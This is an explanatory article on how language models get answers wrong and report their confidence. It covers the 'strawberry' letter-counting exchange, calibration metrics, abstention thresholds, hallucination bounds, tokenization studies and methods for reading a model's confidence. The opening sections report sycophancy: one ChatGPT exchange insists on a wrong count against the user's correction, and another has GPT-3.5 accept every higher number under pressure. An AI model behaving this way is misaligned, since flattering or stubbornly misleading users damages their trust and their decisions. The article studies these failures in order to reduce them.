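# Making language models sure of their answers: external tools and internal confidence

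## What it means for a model to be sure

A large language model is a computer program that takes some text and produces words that could plausibly follow it. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT run on these models, and people use them to look things up, check spelling, do sums and write code. Their answers are fluent whether they are right or wrong, so readers can tell little about an answer's accuracy from its tone. Developers address this problem by attaching outside tools to the model, such as a calculator or a search engine, and by improving the model itself so that it makes fewer mistakes and reports its uncertainty accurately.

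A much-repeated example is an exchange with ChatGPT that Kit Eaton of the business magazine *Inc* published in August 2024. It also appears in *AIs on Rs in "strawberry"* (2024), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log. The user asked how many r's are in "strawberry", and ChatGPT answered two. The user objected that there are three and spelled out the word, counting each r. ChatGPT replied that the user had "cleverly split up the word" and that the count was still two. In a similar exchange in Language Log's *The cosmic jam from whence it came*, a user claimed that many studies had refuted the answer. ChatGPT repeated that there were two r's, one after the t and one near the end.

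Pressure could also push the answer the other way. One reader commented under the 2024 post that GPT-3.5, an older model, started from one r and then accepted every higher number up to seven, as long as the reader went up by one each time. *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science* calls this tendency to agree with the user sycophancy, and traces it to the training that makes models helpful. Asking a chatbot "Are you sure?" is therefore a poor test, since it may stand by a wrong answer or give up a right one.

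Many newer models answer the plain letter-counting question correctly. In *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling*, Rabe, Clymo and Dong (2026) note this improvement but also that recent models still got small variants of the question wrong. Letter counting remains a convenient example because anyone can verify the answer and a one-line program can produce it. In *SyntaxBench*, a set of tests on the characters in words and strings, Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026) point out that ordinary programs handle such operations easily, but language models are unreliable at them and can sound confident while being one character off.

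### How a model produces an answer

A model's input and output are tokens, chunks of text that are often several letters long. The vocabulary typically has 50,000 to 200,000 tokens, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026), an introduction for researchers. Rabe and colleagues show that GPT-4 receives "strawberry" as "str", "aw" and "berry", and most explanations of why models miscount the word's letters start from this split.

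The model uses the tokens so far to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. In Barolo's illustration, after the words "The study found that", "participants" might get 8%, "women" 6%, and thousands of other tokens smaller shares. The system picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the computation until it picks a token that marks the end. If it always picks the most probable token, the same question gets the same answer every time. Most systems add some randomness to the choice, so a second run can give a different answer.

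The probabilities in this loop come from training on a very large body of text, not from looking up facts. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token and adjusts itself when the prediction is off. The probabilities also apply to wordings rather than claims. A model can divide its probability between "three" and "3", which are the same answer, and a token can be very likely simply because the sentence calls for a number at that point. Token probabilities carry some information about whether an answer is right, but they don't directly give the chance that it is.

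### Three meanings of "sure"

A person who wants to be sure of a model's answer may be after any of these:

- **Correctness.** The answer is right.
- **Calibration.** The model's confidence matches how often it is right. Of the answers it gives at 80% confidence, 80% are right.
- **An outside check.** Something other than the model has examined the answer.

People run them together because in everyday life they tend to come together. In language models they often come apart.

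An answer can be correct even when the model's confidence is badly off and nobody has checked the answer. For example, a model might give 99% confidence to every answer in a quiz and get half of them right.

Calibration is a property of a whole set of answers, so a well-calibrated model can still get any single answer wrong. If a model says "two r's, 30% confident", and 30% of the answers it gives at that level are right, its confidence is correct even though this answer is false. A single answer can't show whether 30% was the right figure.

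In the 2024 exchange, the user's correct count of the letters served as an outside check, but ChatGPT kept its own wrong count. Software checks can fail less visibly. The counting function in the programming language Python distinguishes capitals from small letters, so a request to count "R" in "strawberry" returns zero. If the model passes the misspelling "strawbery" to the function, it correctly reports two r's, and the user gets a wrong answer that a program seems to support.

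Tools supply the outside check and often the correct answer too, since the program's count can replace the model's. A computing tool, such as a calculator or a code interpreter, applies fixed rules to its input. Retrieval fetches documents from a private collection or the web for the model to use in its answer.

Improving the model involves two separate tasks, raising its ability and making its confidence accurate. Larni and colleagues measured ability by asking models for the length of a string, a task similar to counting r's. With four worked examples in the prompt, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models answered correctly 69.8% of the time at 2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), 88.0% at 9 billion and 95.8% at 27 billion. Even at 27 billion, about one answer in 24 was wrong, with nothing to mark it. The 2-billion-parameter model could have been almost perfectly calibrated on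 this task by attaching 70% confidence to every answer, without getting any more answers right.

### Measuring confidence

The simplest way to get a confidence figure from a model is to ask for one. Stated confidence, which some papers call verbalized confidence, is the probability of being right that a model gives with its answer, in words or numbers. The same measures apply to stated confidence and to figures obtained in other ways.

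If a model gives ten answers, each at 90% confidence, and gets seven right, its average confidence is 90% and its accuracy is 70%, so the calibration gap is 20 percentage points. When confidence varies from answer to answer, the usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). It is calculated by grouping the answers by confidence, finding the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaging the gaps, weighted by group size. In this example there is only one group, so the ECE is 0.20.

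*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) defines the Brier score as the average of (p − y)² over all answers, where p is the confidence in an answer and y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A lower score is better. Each of the seven right answers contributes (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, and each of the three wrong ones contributes (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. The total is 2.50, so the score for the ten answers is 0.25.

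Had the model given 70% each time, the score would have been 0.21. Some algebra shows where the difference comes from. If a model gives the same confidence c throughout and a share a of its answers is right, the Brier score equals

a(1 − a) + (c − a)².

The second term is the square of the calibration gap, here 0.2² = 0.04. It is zero when c equals a, so the best single figure a model can give is its true accuracy. The remaining 0.21 is the penalty for giving every answer the same figure.

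A model that gives 70% confidence to each of ten answers, seven of them right, is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which three are wrong. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting one half. AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance, when every answer gets the same confidence, and 1 when every right answer gets higher confidence than every wrong one.

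Two more imaginary models, also with seven right answers out of ten, show how far the measures can diverge:

| Confidence given | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on all ten | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% on all ten | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 100% on five, all right; 40% on five, two right | 0 | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| 99% on the seven right; 95% on the three wrong | 0.29 | 0.27 | 1.00 |

The model that splits its answers between 100% and 40% and the one that gives 70% throughout are both perfectly calibrated. The first has a lower Brier score because its confidence also separates good answers from doubtful ones. For this reason, Terven and colleagues warn that a fall in the Brier score does not by itself demonstrate better calibration. The model that gives 99% and 95% ranks its answers perfectly but is poorly calibrated, so a reader who takes 95% at face value will accept all three errors.

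Ten answers are far too few for a real measurement, though they are enough to show the arithmetic. A model that states 90% confidence each time, and is right 90% of the time in the long run, would still get seven or fewer right in about 7% of sets of ten.

### When to abstain

Confidence matters most when it changes what the system does, and its most useful effect is to make the system withhold a doubtful answer. Abstention means declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know". It is the usual alternative to a hallucination, a plausible false statement presented as fact. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no answer that a model could find, but that hallucinations are avoidable because a model can abstain when it is uncertain.

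How uncertain is uncertain enough? That depends on what an error costs. Let a right answer earn 1 point, abstaining 0, and let a wrong answer lose L points. If the chance of being right is p, answering earns on average

p − (1 − p)L.

This is above zero only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). If an error loses 3 points, the model should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds 75%. That threshold is 50% for a 1-point penalty and 80% for a 4-point penalty. With no penalty, as in many tests of language models, the threshold is zero and any guess is worth making.

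The rule is much older than language models; Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, credits it to Chow in 1970. Papers assign points differently. Terven and colleagues derive them from the threshold, so at a threshold of 85% a right answer earns 0.15 and a wrong one loses 0.85, but the decision is the same.

If the four imaginary models lose 3 points for each wrong answer, the one that gives 90% throughout answers all ten questions and scores 7 − 9 = −2. The one that gives 70% throughout is below the threshold, so it abstains on every question and scores 0. It would have got seven right, but abstaining still scores 2 points more than answering everything. The model with the 100% and 40% groups answers five questions and scores 5. The model with the perfect ranking answers everything, because even its wrong answers carry 95% confidence, and also scores −2. Someone who had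 studied its past results could raise the threshold to 97%, and the same confidence figures would then earn 7 points.

All this assumes that the model applies the rule, and small open models barely do. Moon put 1,000 short factual questions to 12 versions of models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and stated the threshold in the prompt. At 75%, all 12 did worse than if they had abstained on every question, losing between 0.23 and 1.08 points a question on the scale used above. On 500 of the questions, Moon added a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain", and average abstention rose from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have increased abstention, but abstention fell by less than one percentage point. The models responded to the explicit option to abstain and hardly at all to the penalty for an error.

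A lack of self-knowledge cannot be the whole explanation. In another test, Moon told the models the probability that a proposed answer was correct, so they only had to compare it with the threshold. On a scale where following the rule scores 1 and ignoring the threshold scores 0, they averaged 0.04. Larger models may do better. Moon cites an earlier trial in which four frontier models abstained more as the threshold rose, though at thresholds of 75% and 90% they too scored lower than they would have by never answering.

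Alternatively, a separate program can read a confidence figure and release the model's answer only if the figure clears a threshold. Terven and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-14B, an open model of 14 billion parameters. They used 500 questions to convert the model's raw scores into calibrated probabilities, then tested the filter on other questions from the trivia collection TriviaQA, with thresholds of 65% and 85%. On average, the filter released answers to 20.2% of the questions, and 23.0% of the released answers were wrong under strict grading, which rejects any answer missing from the reference list. The calibration may also fail to carry over to other questions. When Moon calibrated a similar filter on TriviaQA and used it on PopQA, another set of factual questions, it did worse at the 75% threshold than the line that merely offered "I abstain".

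## Finding out why an answer is wrong

A filter that withholds doubtful answers does not stop the model from making errors. Reducing those errors requires knowing their causes, because a search engine can find a published birthday but is little help in counting the r's in "strawberry". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) sort errors by cause in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, using spelling, letter counting and birthdays as examples.

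Spelling follows patterns that recur throughout the training text. "Greetings" appears there far more often than "greatings", so a model learns the correct form and rarely misspells common words. Letter counting also follows a rule, but the model receives tokens instead of letters, which makes the task harder. Kalai and colleagues call this a poor model, meaning one whose form doesn't fit the rule it has to learn. Birthdays follow no rule, so a model can't work out a person's birthday from their name if the date wasn't in its training text.

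Trigram models, common in the 1980s and 1990s, show how a poor fit forces errors. They predicted each word from only the two words before it. Suppose one must complete "She lost it and was completely out of" with either "her mind" or "his mind", and then complete the same sentence beginning with "He". The two preceding words are "out of" both times, so the model must give the same probabilities. Any probability it gives to "her" goes to the right answer in one sentence and the wrong answer in the other, so on average half its completions are wrong. More training text wouldn't help, but a model that uses more of the sentence would.

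The same four researchers add other causes in the preprint OpenAI published in September 2025. Training text contains falsehoods, which a model can repeat. Some questions are unlike anything in training, and the preprint's example is whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier. Other problems, such as breaking a strong cipher, are too hard for any ordinary computer.

### Why clean training text still produces errors

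Kalai and colleagues show that pretraining, the initial stage of next-token prediction, would lead to errors even if the training text contained no falsehoods. Their argument links writing a correct text to judging whether a given text is valid, which seems easier.

The plausible texts that a model might produce in some setting can be divided into valid texts and errors. For one person's birthday in a fixed format, one date is valid and 364 are errors. In a judging test, half the items are valid texts, drawn in proportion to their frequency in the training text, and half are random errors. Any language model can be used to classify the items, because it assigns a probability to every text. If there are E possible errors, a text is classified as valid when its probability is above 1/E, and as an error otherwise.

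Kalai and colleagues prove that

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ.

The error rate is the probability that the model writes an error, and the misclassification rate is the share of the judging test that it gets wrong. V is the number of valid texts. The last term, δ, is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to texts above the threshold and the share of genuine text that is above it. If errors far outnumber valid texts and δ is small, the error rate is at least about twice the misclassification rate.

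The factor of two comes from the two ways of failing the test:

- The model gives an error a probability above 1/E. That error makes up only 1/(2E) of the test, because all E errors share half of it. The model therefore writes the error at least twice as often as the test contains it.
- The model gives valid texts a probability of 1/E or less. If these texts make up a share s of genuine text, they make up s/2 of the test. When δ is small, the model also puts about s of its own probability on texts at or below the threshold. The valid ones can hold at most V/E of that, so the rest must sit on errors.

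The bound can be very close to the actual error rate, as in the case of an unknown birthday. Suppose the model has learned nothing about the date and spreads its probability evenly over 365 days. Each date gets 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so the model classifies every date as an error. This is wrong only for the true date, which makes up half the test, so the misclassification rate is 50%. No date is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The bound is therefore 1 − 1/364, or 99.725%, and the actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.726%.

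The result depends on δ being small, which Kalai and colleagues describe as a weak form of calibration. This condition concerns the probabilities of whole texts, so a model could meet it and still state very inaccurate confidence in its answers. Pretraining tends to keep δ small because it adjusts the model to improve its predictions. If the model put too much total probability on the texts above the threshold, scaling all those probabilities down would be an improvement.

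A model can avoid the bound by abstaining. Suppose it puts all its probability on "I don't know", which counts as a valid text, while the genuine text always gives the date. The model makes no errors, but δ is 1, so the bound drops below zero and rules nothing out. The bound therefore limits a model fresh from pretraining, but not a chatbot that has learned to abstain in later training. Kalai and colleagues conclude that a model which doesn't hallucinate should be poorly calibrated in this sense. Such a model can still state accurate confidence in the answers it gives.

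### Facts that appear only once

In a test reported in OpenAI's preprint, the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday three times and told it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date is in autumn.

Kalai and colleagues derive a more specific bound for arbitrary facts like this one. A pretrained model's hallucination rate should be at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of birthday facts appear once in the training text, the model should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthday facts.

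The facts a model saw in training help predict how often it errs, because they indicate how many facts it never saw. The idea goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of observations that had occurred only once to estimate the chance that the next would be something new. If 20 of a birdwatcher's 100 sightings are of species seen just once, the next sighting has about a one in five chance of being a new species. Similarly, a body of text that mentions many birthdays only once probably omits many others, and a calibrated model that doesn't abstain has to guess at those.

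The full bound has correction terms. With N training examples and a share s of facts that appear once, it holds with at least 99% probability that

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Here E is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. For birthdays, 2/E is about half a percentage point. The term with N subtracts 11.8 points for a million examples and 0.5 points for a billion. If δ is zero, the lower bound on the error rate in the 20% example is therefore about 8% with a million examples and 19% with a billion. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated model can have an error rate of at most about s, so the bound can't be made much stronger.

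The setting is artificial because every correct answer is random, unrelated to the others and can be worded in only one way. Real facts can often be partly inferred from other information, such as a person's nationality from their surname. But Kalai and colleagues cite a follow-up study by Miao and Kearns that largely confirmed the link between facts that appear once in the training data, calibration and hallucination.

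The result is consistent with models rarely getting a country's capital wrong, since capitals appear many times in training text. It explains less well why models have often invented references to books and articles, even though web pages, CVs and other publications repeat the real ones. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause may be a poor fit, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. A model can therefore get a fact wrong because it never saw the right one or because it stored it badly.

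### A model that never errs

OpenAI's preprint argues that hallucinations are inevitable only for pretrained models, and describes a simple hypothetical model that never hallucinates. The model uses a database to answer a limited list of questions, such as the chemical symbol for gold, and a calculator to work out properly written sums, such as 3 + 8. It replies "I don't know" to everything else.

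If the database is correct, this model never gives a wrong answer, but it answers very few questions. It couldn't count the r's in "strawberry" unless somebody had entered that question in advance, and a small change of wording might keep it from answering. It would score close to zero on a test that gives no credit for abstaining, though penalties for errors wouldn't lower its score.

As the example shows, a model can avoid errors by answering only the few questions for which it has a reliable source and refusing the rest. Answering many questions while keeping errors rare is harder, because it requires dealing with the causes of error one by one.

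### Why models miscount letters

A model that gets someone's birthday wrong may simply not know the date. A question about counting letters contains everything needed to answer it, so errors there need another explanation. Researchers have proposed that the model can't see individual letters because it reads text as tokens, that training text rarely discusses individual letters, and that long words and repeated letters make counting harder.

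"Why Language Models Hallucinate", an OpenAI preprint, reports a test in which DeepSeek-V3 was asked how many D's are in "DEEPSEEK" and told to reply with just the number. In ten trials it answered 2 or 3, and other chatbots gave answers as high as 7. Tokens may be part of the reason, since a model may receive the word as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K" rather than as separate letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers, spelled the word and counted one D. The preprint assumes that the two models had similar training text, and so attributes V3's failure to a poor model rather than to missing data.

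Xu and Ma (2024), in *LLM The Genius Paradox*, tested the explanations more directly. They asked models to count a given letter in each of 500 English words. OpenAI's GPT-4o was right 82.4% of the time, and eight open models scored between 27.2% and 60.8%. Xu and Ma then changed the input so that the models received individual letters. In some trials they put dashes, spaces or commas between the letters, and in others they made the software turn each letter into its own token.

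If the models failed only because tokenization hid the letters, changing the spelling or giving each letter its own token should have clearly improved accuracy. But no spelling change helped every model, and separate letter tokens left accuracy about the same or lowered it. Xu and Ma therefore reject tokenization as the explanation.

The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion. The models were trained on ordinary tokens, so a word split into single letters was unfamiliar input. In *CHARBENCH*, Uzan and Pinter (2026) raise this objection to earlier studies that inserted special characters, and add that the extra characters introduce noise and make the input longer. The experiment does show that making letters visible isn't enough by itself, but it can't show how well a model would count if it had been trained on letters from the start.

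Xu and Ma tested whether models lack training on letters by asking them to judge the sentiment of film reviews and Twitter messages whose words were broken into characters. Accuracy was slightly lower than on normal text but well above chance, which indicates that models can read spelled-out words. However, a model can recognize a hostile review without counting its letters, so the test doesn't rule out the explanation that models have had too little practice at counting.

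Xu and Ma also tested a theoretical prediction that words with more distinct letters are harder, because a model of limited size can keep only a limited number of counts separate. They varied the number of distinct letters while keeping word length fixed, and found no clear effect. But the accuracy of both GPT-4o and Llama 3 declined as words grew beyond ten letters.

### What makes one word harder than another

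Uzan and Pinter left the words intact and looked for patterns in a much larger sample. Their benchmark, CharBench, uses 175,000 strings of 4 to 10 characters. Seven models had to count a given letter, count the distinct letters, and find the position of a letter's first or last occurrence. The prompt allowed only a number as the answer.

Average accuracy was 77.3% for counting a given letter, the easiest task, 48.0% for counting distinct letters, 43.6% for finding the first occurrence and 32.4% for finding the last. GPT-4o did best overall, with 89.5% on counting a given letter. These are older models, but the pattern of their errors still gives evidence about the cause.

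Uzan and Pinter calculated how strongly each property of a word correlated with a correct count of a given letter in it. A correlation of −1 would mean that accuracy falls in an exact straight line as the property increases, and 0 would mean no linear relation.

| Property of the word | Average of seven models | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| How often the letter occurs | −0.31 | −0.34 |
| Length of the word | −0.21 | −0.10 |
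| Average letters per token | −0.14 | −0.08 |
| Number of tokens | −0.05 | 0.01 |

The number of occurrences had the strongest relation to errors, and the models tended to undercount on this task. ChatGPT's answer of "two" for "strawberry" fits both findings. The number of tokens made almost no difference. All these relations are modest, since a correlation of −0.34 accounts for only about 12% of the variation in whether GPT-4o was right.

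Tokens could still be causing the errors, even though the number of tokens in a word has only a weak effect on accuracy. Every word in CharBench reached the models as tokens, so the study compares one way of splitting words with another. If tokens hide letters whether a word is split into two tokens or four, the number of tokens would hardly affect accuracy even if the hidden letters were causing the errors.

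The position tasks give stronger evidence that tokens matter. GPT-4o did worse at locating a letter when the token containing it was longer, with correlations of −0.25 for the first occurrence and −0.26 for the last. No other property that Uzan and Pinter measured had a stronger relation to its accuracy on those tasks. Across the seven models, on average, the letter's position mattered more than token length for the first occurrence, and the word's length mattered more for the last. The effect of long tokens is therefore clearest in GPT-4o, the strongest model.

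Earlier studies had also disagreed about how much tokenization matters. According to Uzan and Pinter, a 2024 study by Zhang, Cao and You found it crucial, while Xu and Ma's paper and a 2024 study by Fu and colleagues on why models struggle to count letters found it insignificant. Fu and colleagues had also linked longer words to more errors.

These results are compatible if counting requires a model both to recover the letters from its tokens and to keep a tally. Position tasks depend heavily on recovering the letters in order, so long tokens do more harm there. The tally gets harder to keep as the letter occurs more often, which would explain why frequent letters cause errors even when the tokens are short, and why giving models separate letters without a way to keep the tally brought so little improvement. This account is plausible but unproven, because nobody in these studies trained two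 otherwise identical models, one on tokens and one on letters.

### What spelling the word out gains

Spelling the word out before answering addresses both parts. Once the model has written the letters separately, it can go through them one at a time and write down a running count. That count becomes part of the text the model uses to produce the next token, so it doesn't have to work out the total in one step.

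Xu and Ma report that GPT-4o solved four word tasks perfectly when it wrote out its reasoning. Without reasoning, its accuracy was 82.4% for counting a given letter, 87.4% for identifying substrings, 92.0% for giving word length and 89.2% for counting distinct letters. The methods went beyond plain spelling and included chain of thought, in which the model writes its steps before the answer, and self-consistency, which takes the most common answer from several attempts.

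Other remedies helped less. Xu and Ma tried four rewordings of each question and a version from an automatic prompt improver, and found no general benefit. They also tested models with extra training in mathematics or programming. When these models answered directly, they were no better at the counting tasks than the general models they were built from. But when Xu and Ma explicitly asked the coding models for Python programs, the programs solved the tasks perfectly.

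The mathematics models' failure suggests that skill at hard problems doesn't necessarily carry over to simple ones. The coding models evidently had the right procedure, since they could write it as a program, but they didn't follow it when they answered directly. Changing how a model works out its answer can help more with such errors than adding knowledge.

If the model leaves out a letter when spelling out a word, it can count the remaining letters correctly and still be wrong, as a program can when it is given the misspelled "strawbery". Spelling out also makes answers longer, and therefore slower and more expensive.

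### How far a model gets before its first error

Average accuracy doesn't show where a model starts to fail. Sato (2026), in *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, proposes a stricter measure called the zero-error horizon. The tester fixes the model, the type of problem and the wording of the prompt, and makes the model always choose its most probable next token. The horizon is the largest n for which the model correctly answers every problem of size n or smaller.

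Sato measured the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on four tasks. These included deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an even or odd number of 1s (parity), checking whether each opening bracket has a matching closing one (bracket balancing), and finding the fewest colours that give linked points different colours (graph colouring).

| Task and measure of size | Horizon | A problem at the next size | Correct answer | GPT-5.2's answer |
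|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication, larger factor | 126 | 127 × 82 | 10,414 | 10,314 |
| Parity, length of string | 4 | 11000 | Even | Odd |
| Brackets, length of string | 10 | An 11-character string | Not balanced | Balanced |
| Graph colouring, number of points | 4 | Five points, four links | 2 | 3 |

The string in the bracket error has an odd number of characters, so it can't be balanced. GPT-5.2 could have rejected it by counting the characters, without matching any brackets.

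The horizons aren't comparable across tasks, because parity up to length 4 covers only 30 strings, while multiplication up to 126 covers 15,876 ordered pairs of numbers. The title also overstates the evidence, which shows that GPT-5.2 got at least one string of length five wrong, not that it can't count to five in general.

The test settings matter too. Sato used the 11 December 2025 version of GPT-5.2 through OpenAI's API, and the multiplication prompt told it to answer with only the integer, which left no room for written steps. To check whether the weakness persisted elsewhere, Sato also gave a short bracket problem to GPT-5.2-Thinking, the reasoning version, in the web interface. As of 22 January 2026 it often failed there as well, though its answers varied between attempts. Reasoning let GPT-4o solve every word-counting task in Xu and Ma's study, but it did not make GPT-5.2 reliable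 on brackets. Later models have their own horizons, and anyone who depends on one of those models would have to measure its horizon.

A horizon also may not hold outside the conditions of the test. When Sato gave Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models the same multiplications in five different wordings, the 14-billion-parameter model's horizon ranged from 26 to 43. A single additional error can also lower the horizon sharply. A model with a horizon of 100 would drop to 9 if it failed one problem of size 10. Sato considers this sensitivity useful in an alarm and recommends taking the lowest horizon from several prompts when safety is at stake.

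### When the same error has different causes

The Qwen2.5 results also show how errors can be used to work out what a model is doing. Accuracy on all products up to 99 × 99 rose from 55.0% in the smallest model (0.5 billion parameters) to 98.6% in the largest (72 billion). The 32-billion-parameter model also reached 98.6%, but its horizon was 33, compared with 42 for the largest model.

The smallest model was more often right about multiplications that appeared frequently in a large collection of web text, with a correlation of 0.27. In the largest model, the correlation was 0.04. The share of wrong answers that were off by a multiple of ten no greater than 100 rose from 58% in the smallest model to 90% in the largest. Such errors leave the last digit correct, as when a person forgets to carry in long multiplication. For example, the 32-billion-parameter model gave 1,006 for 34 × 29, which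 is 986.

Sato interprets this as a shift from memorizing answers to learning arithmetic rules. The evidence is indirect, because a model could learn the pattern of last digits without learning the rest of multiplication. If Sato is right, the same wrong product has different causes in small and large models. A small model would get it wrong because it never memorized the answer, as with a birthday it never memorized. A large model would have mostly learned the rule but make mistakes applying it, so writing out the steps should help it more.

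A calculator can help in both cases. Sato notes that an agent, a model that can call external programs, may have an unlimited horizon for multiplication if it calls a calculator. It can still fail if it works out a small product itself or misuses the calculator's result, and code execution can also fail.

### Matching remedies to causes

To narrow down the cause of a counting or arithmetic error, the user can ask the question again and tell the model to write out the steps. If the answer is then reliably right, the model had the necessary knowledge but lacked a workable procedure. One correct retry proves little, because randomness in the choice of tokens alone can change the answer.

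When a model gets a fact wrong, the user can give it a trustworthy document that contains the answer. If the model then answers correctly, it probably lacked the fact or had stored it badly. If it is still wrong, it may have misread the question or the document, and searching for more documents is unlikely to help.

Abstaining can prevent a wrong answer whatever the cause, but it leaves the question unanswered and works only if the system detects its own uncertainty. The table lists remedies that can produce a correct answer instead, where one exists.

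| Cause of the error | Example | Remedies that can reach it | What they can't fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens suit the task badly | Counting the r's in "strawberry" | Spelling the word out; a computing tool | A misspelling in the steps or in the tool's input |
| The model slips while applying a rule | 127 × 82 | Writing out the steps; a computing tool | A calculation that the model does without the tool |
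| The fact is rare or absent in training text | A little-known person's birthday | Retrieval | A fact that no available document contains |
| The model stores a common fact badly | The title of a published article | Retrieval from a reliable database | Errors in copying or interpreting the record |
| Training text contains a falsehood | A popular misconception | Later training; retrieval from a better source | A source that repeats the falsehood |
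| The question is unlike the training text | A pound of feathers or a pound of lead | Rewording it; training on similar questions | The next unfamiliar wording |
| The problem is too hard to compute | Breaking a strong cipher | None; the model should abstain | The answer remains out of reach |

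## Reading a model's own confidence

A system that abstains on doubtful answers needs a way to detect them. Developers can get a confidence figure from an existing model by reading the probabilities of its output tokens, prompting it to state its confidence, comparing its answers to the same question over several runs, or training a small classifier on the network's internal activations.

| Method | Access needed | Runs per question |
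|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | The probability of each output token | One |
| Stated confidence | The text of the reply | One |
| Agreement among answers | The text of the replies, with some randomness in the choice of tokens | Several, often five to ten |
| Classifier on activations | The numbers inside the network, and questions with known answers for training | One, once the classifier is trained |

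Companies often don't release token probabilities for their leading models, as ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) note in *ConfidenceBench*, a test of stated confidence. Outsiders can then only ask the model to state its confidence as a number, or repeat the question and compare the answers.

### Token probabilities

This method is simplest for multiple-choice questions. A program reads the probabilities of the tokens "A", "B", "C" and "D" and rescales them to add up to 1. If "A" has a probability of 0.60 and the other three letters total 0.35, the confidence in "A" is 0.60/0.95, or about 63%.

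For a longer answer, the program multiplies the probabilities of its tokens. Three tokens with probabilities of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.95 give 0.68. Long answers score low on this measure because they have more tokens, so some programs take the geometric mean instead, which is 0.88 here. That removes the penalty for length, but the result is no longer the probability of any event. Both figures apply to only one wording of the answer.

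In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic avoided the wording problem by showing a model its own proposed answer, asking whether it was true or false, and reading the probability it assigned to "True". They also found that large models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format.

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) shows that post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained model into a chatbot, can worsen a model's calibration. On part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, the model's expected calibration error rose from 0.007 before post-training to 0.074 after it. Kadavath and colleagues had found similar miscalibration in a post-trained model and largely corrected it by making all its probabilities less extreme.

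Another problem is that when a model writes out its reasoning first, the probability of the final token depends on that reasoning. If the model wrongly counts two r's in "strawberry" while reasoning, the token "two" is then almost certain, even if the model was unsure when it started.

### Stated confidence

To get a model's stated confidence, the user asks for it along with the question. ffrench-Constant and colleagues asked for a letter from A to D and a probability from 0 to 100, where 25 meant a pure guess among the four options.

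The confidence figure a model states is a series of tokens, so it may reflect how people write about confidence. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, argues that a model has learned how people express confidence, but not how often they are right when they do. That would explain why models often state high figures, but it doesn't show that the figures are uninformative. According to *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026), Kumaran and colleagues found that a model stores information about its confidence near the answer and retrieves it when stating a figure. The figure therefore comes partly from the process of answering.

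Changing the prompt can also change a model's calibration. Scale AI, which supplies training data and tests for AI, found this with OpenAI's o3 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. A threshold chosen with one prompt may therefore be wrong for another.

### Agreement among repeated answers

If a model gives the same answer in nine runs out of ten, a program can treat 90% as the model's confidence in that answer. Deciding which answers are the same is difficult, because "three", "3" and "There are three r's" mean the same thing but differ as text.

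Semantic entropy solves this by grouping answers by meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues describe it in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024):

1. Ask the question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens.
2. Use a language model to judge, for each pair of answers, whether each one implies the other.
3. Put answers that imply each other in one group.
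4. Calculate the entropy, −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of answers in each group.

Entropy measures how widely the answers are spread. Suppose ten runs give "three" three times, "3" three times, "two" twice, "2" once and "four" once. Counted as text, these are five different answers with an entropy of 1.50. Grouped by meaning, there are six answers of 3, three of 2 and one of 4, and the entropy falls to 0.90. It would be 0 if all ten answers meant the same thing and 2.30 if each meant something different. When a model's token probabilities are available, another version of the measure uses them to weight the groups.

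Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy separated right answers from wrong ones with an average AUROC of 0.79. Entropy without grouping reached 0.69, and the true-or-false question from Kadavath and colleagues reached 0.70. These were open models from 2023, so the figures may not hold for current models.

The main drawback of repeated sampling is the extra runs it requires. Scale AI notes that the method gave better calibration than stated confidence on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, but calls it prohibitively expensive on hard reasoning problems, where a single answer can take thousands of tokens.

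### A classifier on internal activations

As a model processes text, each layer of the network produces a list of numbers called activations. These may contain information about an answer's accuracy that never reaches the text. To extract it, a developer runs the model on questions with known answers, saves the activations from one layer and marks each answer right or wrong. The simplest classifier then calculates

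confidence = 1/(1 + e^−(w·h + b)).

Here h is the list of activations, w gives each one a weight, and b is a constant. Training the classifier means choosing w and b so that right answers get high scores and wrong ones get low scores, without changing the language model.

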